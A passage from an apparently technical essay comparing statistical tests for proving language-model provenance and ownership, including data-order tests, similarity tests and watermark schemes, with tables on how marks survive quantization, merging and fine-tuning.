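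The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. At a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 315,000 examples to reach a p-value of $10^{-8}$. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on data without duplicates, but the model matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$.

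Proving ownership is harder when the owner has only published text. One method looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the owner's training run on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model assigns the text an unusually high probability. For a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the second method gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with 640 tokens, although this p-value is approximate.

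The data order acts as a key, so a dishonest claimant can misuse it in the same way. After seeing the suspect model, a claimant could sort any collection of documents by the probability the model assigns them and call this the training order. An early commitment to the order prevents this, but a claimant could still put the most predictable documents last, and almost every competent model would then show the expected correlation. The judge should therefore require an order derived from a hash of the data, or from a public random number that the claimant could not predict.

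Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on ordinary similarity between models. They send random prompts to the suspect model and its claimed parent and count how often both choose the same next token. They repeat this with control models that the suspect does not descend from. The test reports a match if the claimed parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true matches. Its p-value accounts only for the random choice of prompts, not for how well the controls represent unrelated models.

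### What the tests conclude about company C

These tests give different results for the model that C fine-tuned from the shared base. In the table, A is the claimant and C's model is the suspect.

| Test | What is random | What makes the p-value exact | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and colleagues | A's key | A draws normal noise that does not depend on the text | Rejects A's claim, except at rate α |
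| Zhu and colleagues | Starting weights | Starting weights and training treat all units alike | Finds a relationship, through the base |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, order of the base's data | Data order | The base's developer shuffled the data | Finds a relationship, through the base |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, order of A's fine-tuning data | Data order | A shuffled its fine-tuning data | Rejects A's claim, except at rate α |
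| Nikolić and colleagues | Prompts | Not exact for descent | Depends on whether the base is a control |

Zhu and colleagues detect a real relationship between A and C, and they define any two descendants of one base model as dependent. But this relationship is not evidence that C copied A. The starting weights cannot show whether it did, because A and C both started from the same finished model.

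The data-order test can, because Kuditipudi and colleagues allow the owner to test a single phase of training. A can use the order of its own fine-tuning data, which had no influence on C. But fine-tuning sets are often small. With 10,000 examples, a p-value of $10^{-8}$ requires a correlation of 0.056, near the top of the range they observed.

The similarity test can name the wrong parent if its controls omit the base model. Suppose C's model agrees with A's on 62% of 1,000 prompts, with the base on 70%, and with other models on at most 40%. Without the base among the controls, A leads by about ten standard errors and the tester names A as the parent. More prompts would make this result look more certain. With the base included, the tester rejects A's claim because C's model agrees with the base more often than with A's.

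### How long the marks last

A key solves the problem of the shared base, but the mark must also survive users' changes to the model. Gloaguen and colleagues put several marks into Llama 2 7B, altered the marked models and tested 100 texts of 200 tokens from each. The table gives the share of texts that each detector recognised as marked at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the marked model | Christ and colleagues | Block and colleagues |
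|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to four bits (NF4) | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 93% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 90% towards the original | 35% | 10% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 51% | 66% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 24% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 23% | 29% |

Fine-tuning here means updating all the weights. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, weakened the watermark less. Training a small GPT-2 model on far more watermarked text also made the watermark last longer, but fine-tuning on web text still weakened it substantially.

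By contrast, the independence tests still linked Llemma to its base model after it had been trained further on hundreds of billions of tokens, partly because the tests can compare whole layers of weights instead of detecting a faint signal in short texts. An owner's mark on a fine-tuned model may therefore fade long before the evidence of the model's base does.

### Two schemes from 2026

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, look for the mark in the model's activations, so the judge needs the suspect's weights. The verifier runs a set of challenge prompts and reads the activations of one middle layer at the last token. It keeps only their components in a small subspace, which the owner has chosen because it matters to the model's predictions and changes little under compression. Let $\bar z$ be the average of these components over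 the prompts. The key consists of $M$ directions $b_j$, each with a sign $y_j$ of 1 or −1 that carries one bit of the message. The score is

$$S=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M y_j\,\frac{b_j\cdot\bar z}{\|b_j\|}.$$

Ding and colleagues assume that $S$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for an unmarked model, and use this to calculate the false positive rate at any threshold. But $\sigma_0$ varies between suspects. If the key directions are random in a subspace of dimension $k$, the standard deviation over keys is $\|\bar z\|/\sqrt{kM}$. A suspect with average activations three times as large therefore has scores three times as spread out, and crosses a fixed threshold by accident much more often. Dividing the score by $\|\bar z\|$ would correct this, as GaussMark does by dividing by the length of the gradient.

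The unmarked models in the main comparison are fine-tuned versions of the same five bases, so they are a good test of company C's situation. They scored between −0.22 and 1.37, while the marked versions scored between 3.75 and 6.09. The gap is clear, but five unmarked models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if all five are correctly identified as unmarked, the true rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

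Attacks also narrow the gap between marked and unmarked models. After LoRA fine-tuning, the marked DeepSeek model scored only 0.66, below the unmarked Qwen model's 1.37, so no single threshold works for every base model. All the message bits were still readable, but the accuracies in the attack tests are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the message has only eight bits. A random message of that length has a 1 in 256 chance of matching perfectly. After one attack on Llama 3, only 62.5% of the bits matched, and a random message would match at least that many 36% of the time.

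*VertMark* marks models for specialised fields such as medicine, finance and law, and its verifier needs only the suspect model's answers. The owner picks a rare word, the trigger, and replaces the numbers that represent it with a slightly altered copy of the numbers for a common word in the field. The marked model then treats the two words as near-synonyms. The verifier sends pairs of prompts that are identical except that one uses the trigger and the other uses the common word, and checks whether the answers agree. For tasks where the model writes text, the verifier compares the meaning of the answers.

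The scheme's rejection condition, called reliability, requires that the verifier not mistake unmarked models for marked ones. For tasks with fixed labels, *VertMark* therefore compares the effect of the trigger with the effect of control words. This comparison is needed because an unmarked model may give the same answer whichever word appears. If it keeps its label in 80% of sentences after any rare word replaces the common one, an 80% match rate for the trigger is no evidence of a watermark.

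The controls do not protect against a badly chosen pair. A signature and a hash determine which rare words become triggers, but the owner chooses the common words. If a medical trigger happened to be "pyrexia", a dishonest claimant could pair it with "fever", and any competent medical model would treat the two alike. Company C's model would then pass, and so might models that share no base with A's. If the hash also determined the pairs, the owner could not choose the common words.
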